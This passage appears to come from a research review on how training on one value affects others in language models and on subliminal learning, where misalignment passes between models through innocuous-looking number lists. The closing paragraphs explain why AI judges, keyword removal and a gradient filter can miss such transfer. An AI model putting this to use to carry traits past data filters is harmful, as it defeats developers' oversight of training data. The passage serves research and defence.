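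For the tests, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and another model scored how well each response followed each value. They then calculated the effect of training as the change in score divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model's score for reversibility rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on honesty, it has moved halfway to 1, so the effect is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it has moved halfway to 0, so the effect is −0.5. The result for each model and method is a table with 49 rows and 66 columns.

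To predict these tables, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a list of numbers and computed the cosine between every two values. They compared five kinds of representation:

- an embedding of the value's written description
- an embedding of example answers for and against the value
- a persona vector, which is the average difference in activations between those two sets of answers
- the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned on the answers for the value and one fine-tuned on the answers against it
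- the average gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations at one layer

The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while methods based on written descriptions reached 0.05. Two values can therefore have similar descriptions without training on one affecting the other. Using example answers instead of descriptions improved the predictions substantially, even with the same embedding model.

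The best similarity's correlation of 0.45 means it accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in ranks (0.45 squared is about 0.2). Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for any cosine at 0.89, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while training on A may affect B more than training on B affects A. They calculated the ceiling by correlating each table of effects with a version that averages the two directions. Even a table in which the two directions were unrelated would score about 0.7, since half of each average comes from the original entry, so the actual effects are only moderately symmetric.

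Persona vectors and gradients gave the best predictions among the five methods. The gradients' success supports the kernel account only indirectly, because Liu and colleagues took them with respect to activations, while the kernel uses derivatives with respect to parameters. Their gradients contain only the error signals, one of the two factors in the product form, so two values can look similar by this method even if a layer's kernel is 0 for them.

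Comparing weight differences comes closer to the kernel, because in the kernel regime a change in weights is a weighted sum of parameter gradients. This comparison predicted the effects less well than persona vectors and activation gradients did. But each weight difference comes from two complete fine-tuning runs, so it also includes whatever else those runs changed.

Another result seems to fit poorly with the kernel account, which gives the training pairs the central role. For their main results, the researchers computed gradients on a general set of answers for and against each value. When they used the actual DPO training pairs instead, the gradients predicted the effects of DPO significantly worse. The researchers suggest this is because the general answers differ more clearly in the value itself.

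The way Liu and colleagues used the pairs may also matter. They compared two training gradients, but under the kernel account, predicting how training on honesty affects reversibility requires comparing the training gradient for honesty with the gradient of the test behavior for reversibility. Pairs from public datasets also differ in length, tone and quality, and these differences can make two training gradients similar without affecting the test.

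*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), the earlier post that introduced this gradient method, also found a generally positive correlation between predicted and actual changes in values. It warns that confounders can affect such predictions.

The training method changed the results more than the model did. The tables of effects had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained by the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between DPO and supervised fine-tuning, even within the same model. To predict how a value will spread, a developer can therefore learn more from a trial run with the same method on another model than from any of the five similarities.

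Part of this agreement may arise because some values are easy to strengthen whatever the training data, and so show large effects in every table. Nadaf's first-step forecast similarly identified questions whose answers shift easily under almost any training.

The correlation of 0.45 is consistent with both the concept reading and the surface reading. The 66 values include avoiding padding, avoiding unnecessary hedging and not preaching to the user. Answers that follow all three tend to be short and direct, so training on one could strengthen the others through style alone, and persona vectors would pick up that style too. Liu and colleagues tested values in varied scenarios but did not cross them with topic, style or answer format.

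The researchers also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation an earlier reply that violated those values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors kept to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not correlate significantly with how often models kept to them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

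Training can also spread a trait through text that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to make a language model prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists, and the copy also came to prefer owls. Misalignment spread the same way when the numbers came from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

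The one-step formula explains why a shared starting point matters. Call the model that writes the numbers the teacher and the copy the student. Let o be the question about a favorite animal and n a request for numbers. Suppose the teacher acquired its liking through one small training step of size ε on the question o, where its error was e. That step also changed its output on the number request slightly:

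teacher's change at n ≈ −ε · K(n, o) · e

The student has not changed yet, so when it trains to match the teacher at n, its error is ε · K(n, o) · e. A step of size η on that error changes the student's answer about animals by

student's change at o ≈ −η · K(o, n) · ε · K(n, o) · e = −ηε · K(o, n)² · e

The teacher's own answer changed by −ε · K(o, o) · e. The student's change is scaled by the square of the gradient similarity between the number request and the animal question. That square cannot be negative, even if the similarity is, so the student moves in the same direction as the teacher or not at all.

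Very small similarities can add up in this way. Suppose K is 100 between the animal question and itself, +1 between the question and 5,000 number requests, and −1 between the question and another 5,000. The average similarity to the number requests is zero, but the squared similarities sum to 10,000. If the requests do not affect one another and η = 0.001, the student's answer changes 0.001 × 10,000 / 100 = 0.1 times as much as the teacher's.

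If the teacher and student start from different parameters, the formula contains the product of two different kernels instead of the square of one kernel. That product can be positive for some requests and negative for others, so the contributions tend to cancel.

Real teachers supply written tokens instead of scores, but over many samples each token appears as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so the average error signal is about the same. The argument also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, and a system prompt doesn't change them. A 2026 paper by Camila Blank and colleagues may help fill this gap. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, it suggests that data from a teacher can encode a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations. Adding a fixed vector to activations has the same effect as changing a set of bias parameters, so the formula covers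 that case too.

Someone who reads the number lists will find nothing about owls or insecure code, and an AI judge that rates each list for harmfulness has little evidence to use. The lists change a student model only through the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's own, and through gradient features the two models share, so they don't pass the trait to every model trained on them. Removing dangerous topics or suspicious words from a training set therefore cannot guarantee that the remaining examples are harmless, especially if a related model wrote them.

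Both readings of gradient similarity concern features that a person could find in the examples, such as consent or answer format. Subliminal learning depends on where the examples came from, so a developer also needs a record of which model wrote the training data and which checkpoint that model started from. In principle, a gradient filter could detect subliminal learning by adding up the whole dataset's effect on a specific behavior, but it would have to use the student model's own gradients. The SafeTulu filter took its gradients from a small model unrelated to most of the models it was protecting, so it could easily have missed a trait that passes only between models with the same starting point.
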